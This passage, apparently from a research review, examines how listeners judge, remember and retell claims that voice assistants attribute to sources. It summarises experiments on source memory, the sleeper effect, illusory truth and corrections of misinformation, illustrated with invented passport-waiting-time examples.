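These correlations can't show that attributions or links caused anyone to question an answer. Links may appear more often on disputed subjects or after a user has demanded a source. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, links seem to have left people with less to ask, which is the opposite of what one might conclude from the chat records. When Theta gave only an answer, 71.4% of participants wrote a follow-up question if the answer was right and 65.3% if it was wrong. Adding links cut these figures to 34.4% and 47.1%, though not all follow-up questions are challenges.

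The records also don't include checking that happens elsewhere. A user who opened a link, found that it supported the claim and moved on counts as accepting the answer. Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers or the challenges were correct, so their study measures visible scrutiny, not trust or accuracy.

People's habits and purposes seem to matter more than the wording of an answer. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted users' replies better than the answer's features did, though neither set predicted them well.

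### From the screen to the speaker

Opening a page and finding the figure that contradicted the AI probably helped Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' participants. A listener with no screen can't do this. An assistant could read the supporting passage aloud, but the listener would hear it in the same voice as the claim and couldn't confirm that it came from the named source.

A spoken answer can still name an authoritative source, but this may affect trust differently than a citation on a screen does. On a screen, even a bare number in brackets seems to have raised trust. Gaiser and Utz's listeners, however, rated answers from credible sources no higher than answers with no source. Perhaps people already trust a talking assistant as much as readers trust a written answer with a reference. If so, experiments with on-screen citations overstate how much a well-known name increases trust in a spoken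 answer.

Speech also has an advantage over numbered citations, because someone who hears "according to the passport office" learns the publisher's name without doing anything. Ding and colleagues' participants had to hover over a number to see which site it stood for, and they didn't for nine in ten cited answers. If the assistant names the right source, a listener like Ben, who knows which sources are reliable, can use the name right away to judge the claim.

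The notice that an answer had "no traceable origin" could also work in speech, because it was a sentence, not a link. But the workers in Łajewska and Balog's study could compare supported and unsupported answers side by side, while a listener usually hears only one answer.

In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' study, participants left links unopened about three-quarters of the time, even though the links were in front of them and they had a question to answer correctly. If an assistant sent a link to a listener's phone, the listener might not open it either.

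## Do people remember where a spoken claim came from?

A listener who doesn't check a claim right away may need to judge it weeks later, for example before booking a flight that depends on the new passport. The attribution "according to the passport office" helps then only if the listener still connects it with the claim. The closest experiments used written statements or human speakers, and two of them tested whether people remember that something came from an AI.

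### How researchers test source memory

In a typical test, people study a list of statements, each with a source. After a break, they see the old statements mixed with new ones, pick out the ones they recognise and name the source of each. Researchers often don't warn them about the test, which makes it more like everyday use of a smart speaker.

Counting the right answers overstates what people remember, because some of them are guesses. Suppose Ben, the imaginary listener who knows how reliable each source is, takes such a test a month after hearing claims from the official site and the forum. When he can't remember the source, he tends to guess the official site. Among the claims he recognises, he credits the official site with 76% of those that came from it, but also with 56% of those that came from the forum, so his high score for the official site comes partly from guessing.

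A *multinomial model* separates memory from guessing by treating each answer as the end of a branching series of steps, each with its own probability. In the simplest version, Ben remembers the source with probability *d*. Otherwise he guesses, and he picks the official site with probability *g*:

official site's claims credited to the official site = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *g* = 76%

forum's claims credited to the official site = (1 − *d*) × *g* = 56%

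Subtracting the second line from the first gives *d* = 20%, so Ben remembers the source of one claim in five. He guesses on the other 80%, so *g* is 56 ÷ 80, or 70%. Fuller models add an earlier step, in which people either recognise a statement or guess that it is old. The new statements help to estimate how often people make that guess, because anyone who names a source for a new statement can't be remembering it.

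### Advertising labels

*Source memory for advertisements* reports two experiments that used this method, with 122 and 111 students in Germany. The students read roughly 80 statements about invented brands on a screen, and no AI was involved. Some statements were labelled "Advertisement" and others "Foundation for Brand Testing", which the students believed was a respected independent institute. In the second experiment, a third of the statements had no label. The students rated each statement's credibility based on its content and source, so they had a reason to look at the label. They then spent about ten minutes memorising digits before a surprise test.

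| Statement | Label | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Brand testing | 37% | 24% |
| Plausible | Advertisement | 32% | 8% |
| Plausible | None | – | 4% |
| Implausible | Brand testing | 32% | 14% |
| Implausible | Advertisement | 2% | 8% |
| Implausible | None | – | 0% |

*Estimated chance of remembering the source of a recognised statement*

The students remembered the statements well, with an estimated 74% to 83% chance of recognising each one, but they remembered the labels poorly, even though they had used them in their ratings minutes earlier. They never remembered the advertising label reliably better than the institute's, and in two of the four comparisons they remembered it reliably worse, although people might be expected to remember an untrustworthy source especially well, as a warning.

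When students couldn't remember the label, they guessed from the content, and were more likely to attribute an implausible statement to advertising than a plausible one, regardless of its actual label. For example, "Only the cornflakes from the brand Auve make breakfast irresistible" sounds like an advertisement. But the researchers had assigned the labels at random, so plausibility didn't indicate the source. Subject matter may explain some of the effect. One of the plausible statements said that a brand of glucose tablets had done well in a standardised test, which is what a testing institute would publish.

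Outside the laboratory, guessing like this often works, because reliable sources tend to publish more plausible claims. It fails when a claim is plausible but false. If Ben guesses the official site 70% of the time for plausible claims, he will credit it with 56% of the plausible falsehoods he recognises from the forum. Because he trusts the official site at 95%, he may then believe those falsehoods more strongly than he did when he heard them. In effect, he counts the same impression twice, since he infers a good source from the claim's plausibility and then treats that source as further evidence for the claim.

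Guessing would not help much with the passport figures. Three, six and ten weeks are all believable, so a listener could not easily tell from the number whether it came from the passport office, the newspaper or the forum.

People may remember a source better when knowing it helps them decide whether to believe a claim. *Source memory for advertisements* describes an earlier experiment in which people read statements from Hans, who always told the truth, Paul, who always lied, and Fritz, who told the truth half the time. People remembered Hans and Paul better than Fritz. If the same holds for spoken attribution, listeners should remember an outlet they already trust or distrust better than an unfamiliar website, whose name gives them almost no help in judging the claim.

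### Remembering who spoke and whom the speaker cited

People seem far better at remembering who said something in a conversation. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) brought 20 groups of three young adults into a laboratory. Two of the three talked for five minutes while the third sat nearby playing computer chess, and they rotated until each pair had talked. All three then watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics and, without warning, had to write down everything they could remember of all three conversations, including who said what.

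| Role in the conversation | Ideas recalled | Speaker named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Said it | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| Was told it | 22.9% | 96.1% |
| Overheard it | 12.1% | 90.0% |

The last column covers only ideas that people recalled correctly and attributed to someone. These were probably the ideas they remembered best, whereas students in the advertising experiments were asked about every statement they recognised. Guessing also inflates the figures. An overhearer had only two speakers to choose from, so someone who remembered the speaker about 80% of the time and guessed at random otherwise would get 90% correct. That 80% is still more than twice the best figure for the labels.

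The overhearers were like people half-listening to a smart speaker while cooking. Because they were distracted, they recalled only about half as many ideas as the people being spoken to, but they were nearly as good at saying who had spoken.

These figures can't be applied to the sources an assistant cites. In a conversation, people hear an idea in the speaker's voice and from where the speaker is sitting, and the idea usually fits with other things that person has said. Remembering any of this gives them a clue to who the speaker was. A cited source provides none of these clues. If a friend says, "The paper says passports take ten weeks," the friend's voice and face help the listener remember who was speaking, but only the words "the paper says" point to the source. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues scored memory for who in the room had expressed each idea, not for whether that person had been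 quoting somebody else.

An assistant uses the same voice for every source, so a listener can remember hearing a claim from the kitchen speaker without knowing whether it came from the passport office. An experiment with written stories is closer to this situation because one narrator reports what several people said. Eerland and Zwaan (2018), in *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Source Memory*, had Americans read a story in which four colleagues, Jake, Mike, Olivia and Tammy, talked in a pub and made 12 remarks each. Readers then answered 24 questions, such as who had asked whether someone had brought an umbrella, by choosing from the four names. The study did not involve AI, and readers answered the questions right after the story.

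In four experiments with 140 to 272 readers each, readers chose the right name for a remark 46% to 62% of the time. Guessing evenly among four names would give 25%, so these scores correspond to remembering the name for roughly 28% to 49% of the remarks. In the last experiment, readers correctly judged whether a remark had appeared in the story 85% of the time.

Readers often remembered something about the person even when they chose the wrong name. In the first three experiments, they got the person's gender right for 74% to 83% of the remarks, compared with 50% by guessing. A listener might likewise remember that a claim came from "some government site" without knowing which one, and that could be nearly as useful as the name for judging the claim.

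Readers were also better at remembering who made a remark when it was reported in indirect speech ("Tammy said that she liked the food") than in direct speech ("Tammy said, 'I like the food'"). The advantage was 6 to 10 percentage points, but for names it was statistically reliable only in the third and fourth experiments, in which the story also described each colleague's appearance. Eerland and Zwaan suggest that a direct quotation shifts the reader from the narrator's point of view to the character's, which weakens the link between the remark and the name that introduced it. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the name came before or after a quotation.

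The sentence "According to the passport office, a new passport takes six weeks" keeps the assistant's point of view, so it is closer to indirect speech than to a direct quotation. If the assistant read out the office's exact words, a listener might remember the wording better but find it harder to remember who said it. The effect may not carry over to speech, where a change of voice or a pause could mark a quotation.

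### Hearing compared with reading

A few studies compare source memory after hearing and reading, but "source" in them doesn't mean a publisher. In *Differential effects of ongoing EEG beta and theta power on memory formation*, 19 people studied written and spoken words and later chose each word's source from a set of pictures. They recalled the source of 18.3% of the written words and 17.4% of the spoken ones. Recognition of the words was also almost identical, at 67.3% and 67.9%.

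Over a few seconds, people may remember the source of something better if they heard it than if they saw it. Immediately after seeing something, people can fail to report its source if they didn't expect the question. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Short-Term Source Amnesia Does Not Persist in Auditory Modality*, found this failure consistently when all the material was visual, but not when some or all of it was heard. The finding comes from a conference abstract and concerns working memory, so it is weak evidence of what a listener will remember a month later.

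In *Did You See What He Saw?*, a small experiment on eyewitness memory, 94 people watched a video and then read or heard what they believed was another person's account of it. Readers later answered questions about the video more accurately than listeners, whether or not the account contained false details. Wrong answers can come from misremembering a detail in the account as part of the video, but the questions didn't ask where each detail came from.

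This evidence gives little reason to think that hearing a source is in itself worse for memory than reading it. Hearing may even help people remember figures. Gurney and colleagues cite research in which people recalled longer strings of digits after hearing them than after seeing them.

### Remembering that an AI was the source

Someone who has forgotten the newspaper might still remember getting the figure from an AI, and could treat it with as much caution as they think AI deserves. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory with 101 German speakers. They asked participants to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites. Three sites had AI-written content, as ChatGPT does, and three had human-written content, as Wikipedia does. After another task, participants took a surprise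 test in which they picked the website for each statement or said it was new.

Metzger and colleagues used a model that separates remembering the exact website from remembering only whether it was one of the AI sites or one of the human ones. The first two rows of the table give their estimates. The other two show how often people would have answered correctly, including lucky guesses.

| Measure | AI-written sites | Human-written sites |
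|---|---|---|
| Remembered the website | 1% | 5% |
| If not, remembered the kind of site | 0% | 12% |
| Named the right website | 18% | 22% |
| Named the right kind of site | 51% | 56% |

*The last two rows are calculated from the published estimates, for old statements that people called old*

Guessing would give about 17% for the website and 50% for the kind of site, so people had almost no memory of either. Yet they had an estimated 79% chance of recognising a statement. Metzger and colleagues warn that participants may not have paid attention to the websites at all. If so, the result doesn't show that participants ignored the difference between AI and human writing in particular. Metzger's team plans a second study that makes the sources more noticeable.

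Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, studied people who had worked with an AI themselves, whereas participants in the previous study only looked at screenshots. 184 people in Britain and the United States came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They used a text chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again and said whether the idea and the wording were their own or came with AI support.

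| Idea from | Sentence from | Remembered the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |

Guessing evenly between the two possible answers would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy in the third row is well below that, meaning that people who had explained an AI's idea in their own words usually claimed the idea as theirs. People seem to have inferred where an idea came from partly by recognising who had written the sentence. This worked when the idea and sentence had the same source but often failed when they didn't. People also overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

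A person who hears "ten weeks" from an assistant and later tells the family "it'll take about ten weeks" has also put an AI's information into their own words. If memory works the same way here, that person may come to think of the figure as something they simply know. This is a guess, because inventing solutions to a problem differs from learning a fact, and people may care less about where a fact came from than about who had an idea.

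Neither experiment used speech or asked people which outlet an AI had cited, which would require them to remember a source one step further back than the AI itself. Metzger and colleagues' participants could barely remember the website they had been looking at, so people would probably not do much better at remembering an outlet the website had mentioned in passing.

### Hedges and pauses in memory

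A hedge could substitute for a forgotten source if people at least remembered that the claim was doubtful. Liu and Fox Tree (2012), in *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, studied how people remember exact quantities they heard in spontaneous human speech. Some quantities came with a hedge, some with the word "like", as in "like ten weeks", and some with neither. The study did not involve AI.

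In one experiment, listeners retold what they had heard to another person and were less likely to pass on hedged quantities than quantities marked with "like" or unmarked ones. In the other, listeners answered questions on their own and remembered hedged quantities better than those marked with "like". Listeners in the first experiment therefore probably left out hedged details because they considered them too unreliable to repeat, not because they had forgotten them. The second experiment doesn't establish that people remember hedged quantities better than unmarked ones, since the advantage it found was over "like".

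This is more encouraging for voice assistants than most of the evidence on source memory. If an assistant hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, listeners may repeat fewer of its errors to others. But Liu and Fox Tree measured memory and retelling, not belief, so listeners might still act on a hedged figure that they don't repeat.

Hesitations can also affect what people remember. *The Effect of Disfluency on Memory for What was Said* (Diachek and Brown-Schmidt, 2023) reports four experiments in which people heard recorded sentences that were either fluent or interrupted just before a particular word. The interruption was a filler ("her um leg"), a silent pause or a repetition ("her, her leg"). All three made people more likely to remember the next word, but only when it came at the end of the sentence. The interruptions apparently helped by drawing attention to what followed.

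In an earlier experiment that Diachek and Brown-Schmidt describe, people who heard stories containing "um" and "uh" recalled more of the plot, including parts that didn't follow a hesitation. Coughs in the same stories made recall worse.

An assistant that says "According to, um, the passport office" hesitates near the start of the sentence, where the later experiments found no benefit. Even at the end of a sentence, a hesitation might only help a listener remember hearing the words "passport office", not which claim the office had made. The hesitation could also lower belief in the claim, since listeners in Brennan and Williams's research took a delay before an answer to mean the speaker was unsure.

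### Passing a claim on

People can also lose a claim's source when they retell it. Marsh (2007), in *Retelling is not the same as recalling*, explains that what people say when they retell an event depends on their goals and audience, so retellings are often incomplete or distorted. These retellings affect what people later remember, partly because they rehearse only the parts they choose to tell. Harris and McDermott (2025), in *The effect of social retelling on event recall*, also note that people often describe an event less factually in company than when they are trying to be accurate. Someone who repeats the passport figure at dinner has little reason to say where it came from, and each time they leave the source out, they rehearse the claim without it.

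Listening may make the retold version even cruder. *Hearing the Bad, Reading the Good* describes three experiments in which 4,589 people listened to or read news that presented different sides of an issue. Listeners formed simpler and more negative interpretations than readers and passed these on to others. *How does listening versus reading alter consumers interpretations of news*, a summary of research on the same question, attributes the difference to pace, because listeners can't slow the information down and so concentrate on its most striking parts. A publisher's name is rarely one of those parts, but the experiments examined how people interpreted the news, not whether they remembered its source.

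Some languages make it harder to drop every sign that a claim is second-hand. In Turkish, the ending of a past-tense verb can show how the speaker knows about an event. *Geldi* means "came" and suggests direct knowledge, while *gelmiş* means "came, as I've heard" or "came, it seems". A Turkish speaker who repeats a claim about a past event can therefore mark it as hearsay without adding any words.

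But the ending doesn't identify the source. A speaker would use *gelmiş* for something they had learned from a newspaper, a neighbour or a travel forum, or had worked out from evidence. An assistant has witnessed almost nothing that it reports, so it could use the same ending for nearly every past event. Listeners would then be unable to tell from the ending or the assistant's voice whether a claim came from the passport office or the forum.

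## What happens to belief once the source is forgotten?

Someone who doubts a three-week passport estimate because it came from a travel forum may remember the estimate a month later but forget where it came from. Some psychologists have tested whether a message that people first discounted becomes more convincing with time, and others have tested whether a claim seems truer when people meet it again. None of the experiments below involved an AI, and in nearly all of them participants read the material. The experiments measured attitudes or how true a statement seemed, so they don't show whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

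### The sleeper effect

A *discounting cue* is a reason to disbelieve a message, such as an untrustworthy source or a disclaimer. The *sleeper effect* occurs when a message that people first discounted becomes more influential over time. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the idea to research on American soldiers during the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after the army had shown some of them a propaganda film with sound. Persuasion usually fades, but the difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers suggested, as one explanation, that people forget the source of information faster than the information itself.

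Hovland and Weiss tested this in 1951 with printed messages from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. Most people could still name the source at the delayed test, so Hovland and Weiss proposed instead that people remember the source but no longer think of it when they consider the topic. If so, tests of source memory may overstate how much a source still helps. A listener who could say, if asked, that "three weeks" came from a forum might not think of the forum while booking a flight.

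Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. In seven tests with 656 people, Gillig and Greenwald found no *absolute* sleeper effect, in which belief in the discounted message rises. They found only a *relative* sleeper effect, in which trusted sources lose their advantage over distrusted ones because belief in the trusted sources' messages fades.

Either kind would reduce discernment. Ben, the imaginary listener who knows how reliable each source is, does better than Ana only because he believes the official site more than the forum. He loses that advantage if he comes to believe them equally, whether by believing the forum more or the official site less.

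### Why doubt might fade first

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments on when the absolute effect occurs. In the first 16, a total of 478 people read short messages on a computer screen and gave their opinions later in the same session. Some messages praised an invented brand and were attributed to either its manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Others argued for a public policy. When the discounting cue came after the message, belief rose slightly over time (an average effect of 0.065 in standardised units). When it came before or alongside the message, belief didn't rise (−0.016). Even with the cue last, only four of the 13 tests found a significant rise.

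The last experiment used a longer delay. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week, underlining the main points. An editor's note, read either before or after the article, said new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Six weeks later, interviewers phoned the students for what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Students who had read the note after the article now agreed with the article more than they had at first, while those who had read the note beforehand did not. Only 8.4% could recall what the note said.

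Pratkanis and colleagues explain these results by *differential decay*. On this account, the message and the cue act like two opposing messages whose effects fade at different rates, and the effect of the one that comes first tends to last longer. People who learn that a source is bad only after reading the message have already absorbed its arguments, and they don't connect those arguments with the source well in memory. Those told beforehand are more likely to argue with the message as they read and to remember it together with its source.

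An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose an assistant gives a detailed case that passports now take only three weeks, then adds that it all came from one forum post. The case adds 0.60 to the listener's belief, measured on some scale, and this effect halves every four weeks. The forum's name subtracts 0.50, and this effect halves every week. After *t* weeks:

net effect = 0.60 × 2^(−*t*/4) − 0.50 × 2^(−*t*)

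| Weeks | Effect of the message | Effect of the cue | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The net effect triples in two weeks, although the listener has learned nothing new. It then falls as the message's influence fades too. By the eighth week, the listener believes the claim about as much as someone who was never told about the forum.

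For this rise to occur, the doubt has to fade faster than the claim's own effect and be strong at the start. If both halved every four weeks, the net effect would shrink from 0.10 to 0.05 in the first four weeks. If the forum's name subtracted only 0.20 at the start, the net effect would begin at 0.40, reach about 0.41 within a week and then decline. Gaiser and Utz's listeners rated answers from less credible sources only about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale, which would have left little room for a sleeper effect.

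### How large the effect is

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They measured how much agreement with a message rose or fell between the first test and a later one, in standard deviations (*d*).

| What people received | Change over time (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Message with a trusted source or similar cue | −0.21 |
| Message with no cue | −0.11 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
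| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement with discounted messages rose by 0.08, but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message. The average result is therefore a relative sleeper effect, in which trusted sources lost much of their advantage, mainly because belief in their messages faded.

At the first test, messages from trusted sources were no more persuasive than messages with no source information. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that people assume a source is credible unless they learn otherwise. Gaiser and Utz's listeners seemed to make the same assumption.

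The average hides larger effects under some conditions:

| Condition | Cue before message (*d*) | Cue after message (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| People read the message once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| People read it more than once | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic mattered little to them | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Topic mattered a lot | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| They knew little or a moderate amount about it | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| They knew a lot | 0.02 | 0.25 |

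*The 0.09 appears with a minus sign in the original, but its confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.21 shows that it should be positive*

Belief rose reliably over time only when the cue that raised doubt came after the message and people were able or motivated to think about the message. People who think carefully about a message remember its arguments better, so they have more reason to believe it once the doubt fades. Someone using an answer to plan a trip may therefore be more prone to this sleeper effect than someone who half-hears the same answer while cooking.

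Belief also rose more after disclaimers, which state outright that a message is wrong, than after cues that the source was untrustworthy (0.22 versus 0.02). The smaller figure is more relevant here because spoken attribution names a source. Even when researchers named the untrustworthy source after the message, belief rose by only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. The best-known sleeper effects, including the one with the editor's note, mostly came from disclaimers.

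This evidence is a limited guide to spoken answers. Three-quarters of the data sets used written messages, and only 8% used audio. Half the groups that received a discounting cue had 27 people or fewer, and Kumkale and Albarracín note that a typical study was too small to detect even an effect of 0.20. The average message was about 500 words long and made five arguments, whereas a spoken answer such as "three weeks" gives the listener no arguments to remember after the doubt fades.

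Most explanations of the effect depend on how well people remember the cue, but researchers measured this in only 22% of the data sets. In the 11 data sets that reported how many people remembered the cue, belief rose more when fewer people remembered it. The length of the delay made no reliable difference, perhaps because people forget the arguments as well as the source.

### Meeting the claim again

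People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, people see a list of obscure statements, then rate the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones. They usually rate the repeated statements higher, by about half a standard deviation according to a review cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020).

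The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. That can be a sensible shortcut when most of what people hear is true. But repetition raises belief in false statements as well as true ones, so it doesn't help people tell them apart.

People may hear a claim more than once when it comes from a voice assistant. A listener who misses the passport figure has to ask again, and so hears the whole claim twice. The listener may then tell the family, and a week later someone repeats "ten weeks" at dinner. The figure sounds familiar and may even seem to have a second source, although both versions came from the same assistant.

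### Does a doubtful source protect against repetition?

Nadarevic and colleagues ran four on-screen experiments, each with 64 to 91 students. All four varied the source, and the last three also varied whether students had seen a statement before. In the first two, the trusted sources were institutions and scientific journals, and the doubtful ones were people with no relevant expertise, such as a restorer commenting on a university. In the other two, the statements looked like Facebook posts from either real or invented news outlets. Students rated each statement's truth from 1 to 6.

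| Experiment | Trusted source | No source | Doubtful source | Repeated | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.36 | 4.06 | 3.73 | – | – |
| Second | 4.55 | 4.17 | 3.88 | 4.28 | 4.11 |
| Third | 3.90 | 3.49 | 3.43 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Fourth | 3.61 | – | 3.33 | 3.91 | 3.37 |

A doubtful source lowered truth ratings, but repetition raised them about as much for doubtful sources as for trusted ones. In the fourth experiment, students rated repeated headlines from invented outlets as truer than new headlines from real outlets.

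That experiment also included headlines that contradicted ones the students had already seen, such as one that named Italy instead of Turkey as the producer of 70% of the world's hazelnuts. Students rated these 3.14 for truth, below the 3.37 for new headlines, and a trusted source didn't prevent the drop. Someone who has already heard "ten weeks" might find "six weeks" harder to believe, even from the passport office. Nadarevic and colleagues didn't check which statements were true, so their results show how true the statements seemed to students, not how accurately students judged them.

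The students could see the source while they were judging each statement, so they didn't have to remember it. Someone who hears a claim from an assistant and hears it again later gets the source only the first time. Nadarevic and colleagues describe an experiment by Law that is closer to this situation. People saw marketing claims from a consumer report or a television commercial, then rated them 15 minutes later without the source. They believed the consumer report's claims more than the commercial's, but only if they remembered where the claims had come from. When they didn't remember, they rated even the commercial's claims as truer than claims they hadn't seen before.

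Henkel and Mattson (2011) found similar results in *Reading is believing*, where undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. Repeated statements seemed more valid whichever source they came from, over different delays. It made no difference whether students learned that a source was unreliable before or after reading its statements. Repetition helped them remember the source, but they remembered the unreliable source no better than the reliable one.

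Begg, Anas and Farinacci's 1992 paper is one of the main early tests of this question. According to *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors*, they gave people obscure statements marked as true, marked as false or left unmarked. Later researchers cite the paper for opposite conclusions. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, cite it as evidence that repetition increases belief even when the source is untrustworthy. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, cite its fourth experiment, in which repetition did not increase belief in statements in an untrustworthy voice. Both citations can be right if the paper's experiments had different results.

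The experiment with the untrustworthy voice is the one most like hearing a spoken answer, but it may not apply to voice assistants. When a dishonest speaker has a distinctive voice, listeners can doubt a claim just by remembering how it sounded. An assistant relays every claim in the same voice, so remembering the sound doesn't help users identify claims from unreliable sources.

Bell and colleagues ran a larger test with 527 adults, who read 60 statements about invented products. Prominent labels marked some as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies, while the rest had no label. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated these statements and 60 new ones, all without labels. They rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones. The earlier labels made no significant difference (p = .052 for advertising), although participants had seen them only minutes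 before. The proportion of advertising, 20% or 60% of the statements, also made no difference.

Forgetting the sources would hurt Ben's accuracy more than the boost from repetition would. If he could no longer tell the official site's claims from the forum's and believed all of them at 72.5%, his Brier score would worsen from 0.149 to 0.199, the same as Ana's. If repetition then raised his belief in every claim by 10 percentage points (an invented figure), his score would worsen only to 0.209.

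### Judging a claim when it first arrives

People can resist the effect of repetition if they think about accuracy from the start. In a second experiment with 519 adults, Bell and colleagues asked participants to rate the truth of each statement when they first read it. At the later test, repeated statements seemed no truer than new ones. Participants rated statements from advertising slightly lower, so a little of their first judgement had survived. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes store a note of "true" or "false" with a statement and retrieve it later.

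This protection may not last. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week, even though participants had judged accuracy at the start. A source's effect on credibility can also fade. Participants in *Source memory for advertisements* rated each statement's credibility when they first saw it and again at the later test. The label had a large effect on the first rating and a much smaller one on the second.

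How people classify a claim may also matter. Riesthuis and Woods had 552 people read facts, false statements and opinions in three online experiments. Repetition made even the opinions seem truer when people had first sorted the statements by topic, but there was no evidence of this when they had first identified a statement as an opinion. A listener who thinks of the forum post as one person's opinion might also be protected from this effect. But "a new passport takes three weeks" is worded as a fact, and the listener can tell only from the attribution that it may be a guess.

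People who ask an assistant a practical question may consider unprompted whether the answer is right. They have less reason to do so when they hear a fact in a news briefing or an AI-generated podcast. The accuracy experiments therefore suggest that repetition will increase belief more for claims people hear in passing than for answers they asked for.

### Naming the source first or last

An assistant can say "According to a travel forum, a passport takes three weeks" or "A passport takes three weeks. That's from a travel forum." None of these studies compared these two orders in speech and measured belief weeks later, so what follows is a prediction.

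For a long answer from a weak source, research on the sleeper effect predicts that naming the source last will produce stronger doubt that fades faster. In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, people who got the cue to doubt the message last, and were able and motivated to think about the message, were at first only 0.11 standard deviations more persuaded than people who had received no message. In the other conditions, the figure was 0.29. Adding the later changes and adjusting for drift among people who had received no message gives about 0.28 with the cue last and 0.19 with the source first. These figures come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that naming the source last could help listeners more if they act on the answer that day, while naming it first could help more if they act a month later.

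The order should matter much less in a one-sentence answer. When Pratkanis and colleagues put the source directly below a message on the same screen, they found no significant sleeper effect. They suggested that people could look at the source first or keep the message in mind until they reached it. Listeners can't look ahead, but they can easily remember "three weeks" for the second or two before they hear "that's from a travel forum".

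A trusted source should also have a more lasting effect when it is named before the claim, because differential decay applies to reasons for belief as well as reasons for doubt. In research on corrections, *The continued influence effect and situation models* similarly reports that a source's credibility had more influence when people learned of it early. Naming a trusted source first may still make little practical difference, since listeners seem to believe an unattributed answer about as readily as one from a public authority.

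Repetition will probably make a claim seem truer whether the source comes before or after it. Henkel and Mattson's students believed repeated statements more whether they learned about the unreliable source before or after reading them. Sources had their clearest effect in Nadarevic and colleagues' experiments, where people could see them while judging the claims. A listener who asks the same question again should therefore benefit from hearing the source again, wherever it comes in the sentence.

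## Does a named source make a spoken correction work better?

False information can keep affecting people's reasoning after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. If an assistant says on Monday that a passport takes ten weeks and on Tuesday that this was wrong, a listener may accept the correction and still plan a holiday around ten weeks. Naming a source might make the correction more effective, but nearly all the relevant experiments used written material, and none of those discussed below set out to study corrections from an AI. Most measured how much people relied on the false claim in their reasoning, which can differ from what they say they believe.

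### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, people read a news report a paragraph at a time. One widely used report describes a waterworks that has stopped taking water from a river because of large numbers of dead fish. An early paragraph says that a nearby company dumped toxic waste, and a later one retracts this, saying there is no evidence against the company. After a delay, people answer questions such as what could prevent similar incidents. They can answer without mentioning the company, so blaming it suggests they still rely on the retracted claim.

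Researchers then compare reliance with and without the false claim:

continued influence = reliance after the correction − reliance when the report never made the claim

In the first experiment in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), 292 Americans read five invented articles. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average score was 4.11 for articles without the false claim, 6.87 for articles with it, and 4.62 when a correction followed. The correction removed all but 0.51 of the 2.76 points the claim had added.

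### Why a retracted claim survives

According to the retrieval-failure account, people store both the claim and its correction. A question about the dead fish brings the company to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* connects this account with source monitoring, since people who find a claim familiar but don't recall its context can mistake it for a true one.

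On the *model-updating account*, the problem starts earlier. As people read, they build a mental model of the event in which the company's waste explains the dead fish. The retraction removes that explanation without replacing it, so people don't fully revise the model. This would explain why corrections work better when they supply another cause, though the retracted claim often has some influence even then.

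A listener should therefore give up "ten weeks" more easily if the assistant also supplies the right figure. These experiments are only loosely comparable, because most of them concern the causes of events, and a number that explains nothing else may be easier to replace. They are more comparable once the listener has made plans that depend on the figure.

### Trustworthy sources and expert sources

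A source may be believable because it is honest or because it knows the subject. Ecker and Antonio (2021) varied these two qualities separately in *Can you believe it?*. In their first experiment, 53 Australian students read news reports with retractions from sources that differed in trustworthiness and expertise, did a ten-minute task, and then answered questions.

| Source of the retraction | Low expertise | High expertise |
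|---|---|---|
| Low trustworthiness | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| High trustworthiness | 4.37 | 4.33 |

*Average reliance on the false claim, from 0 to 10; with no retraction, the average was 5.31*

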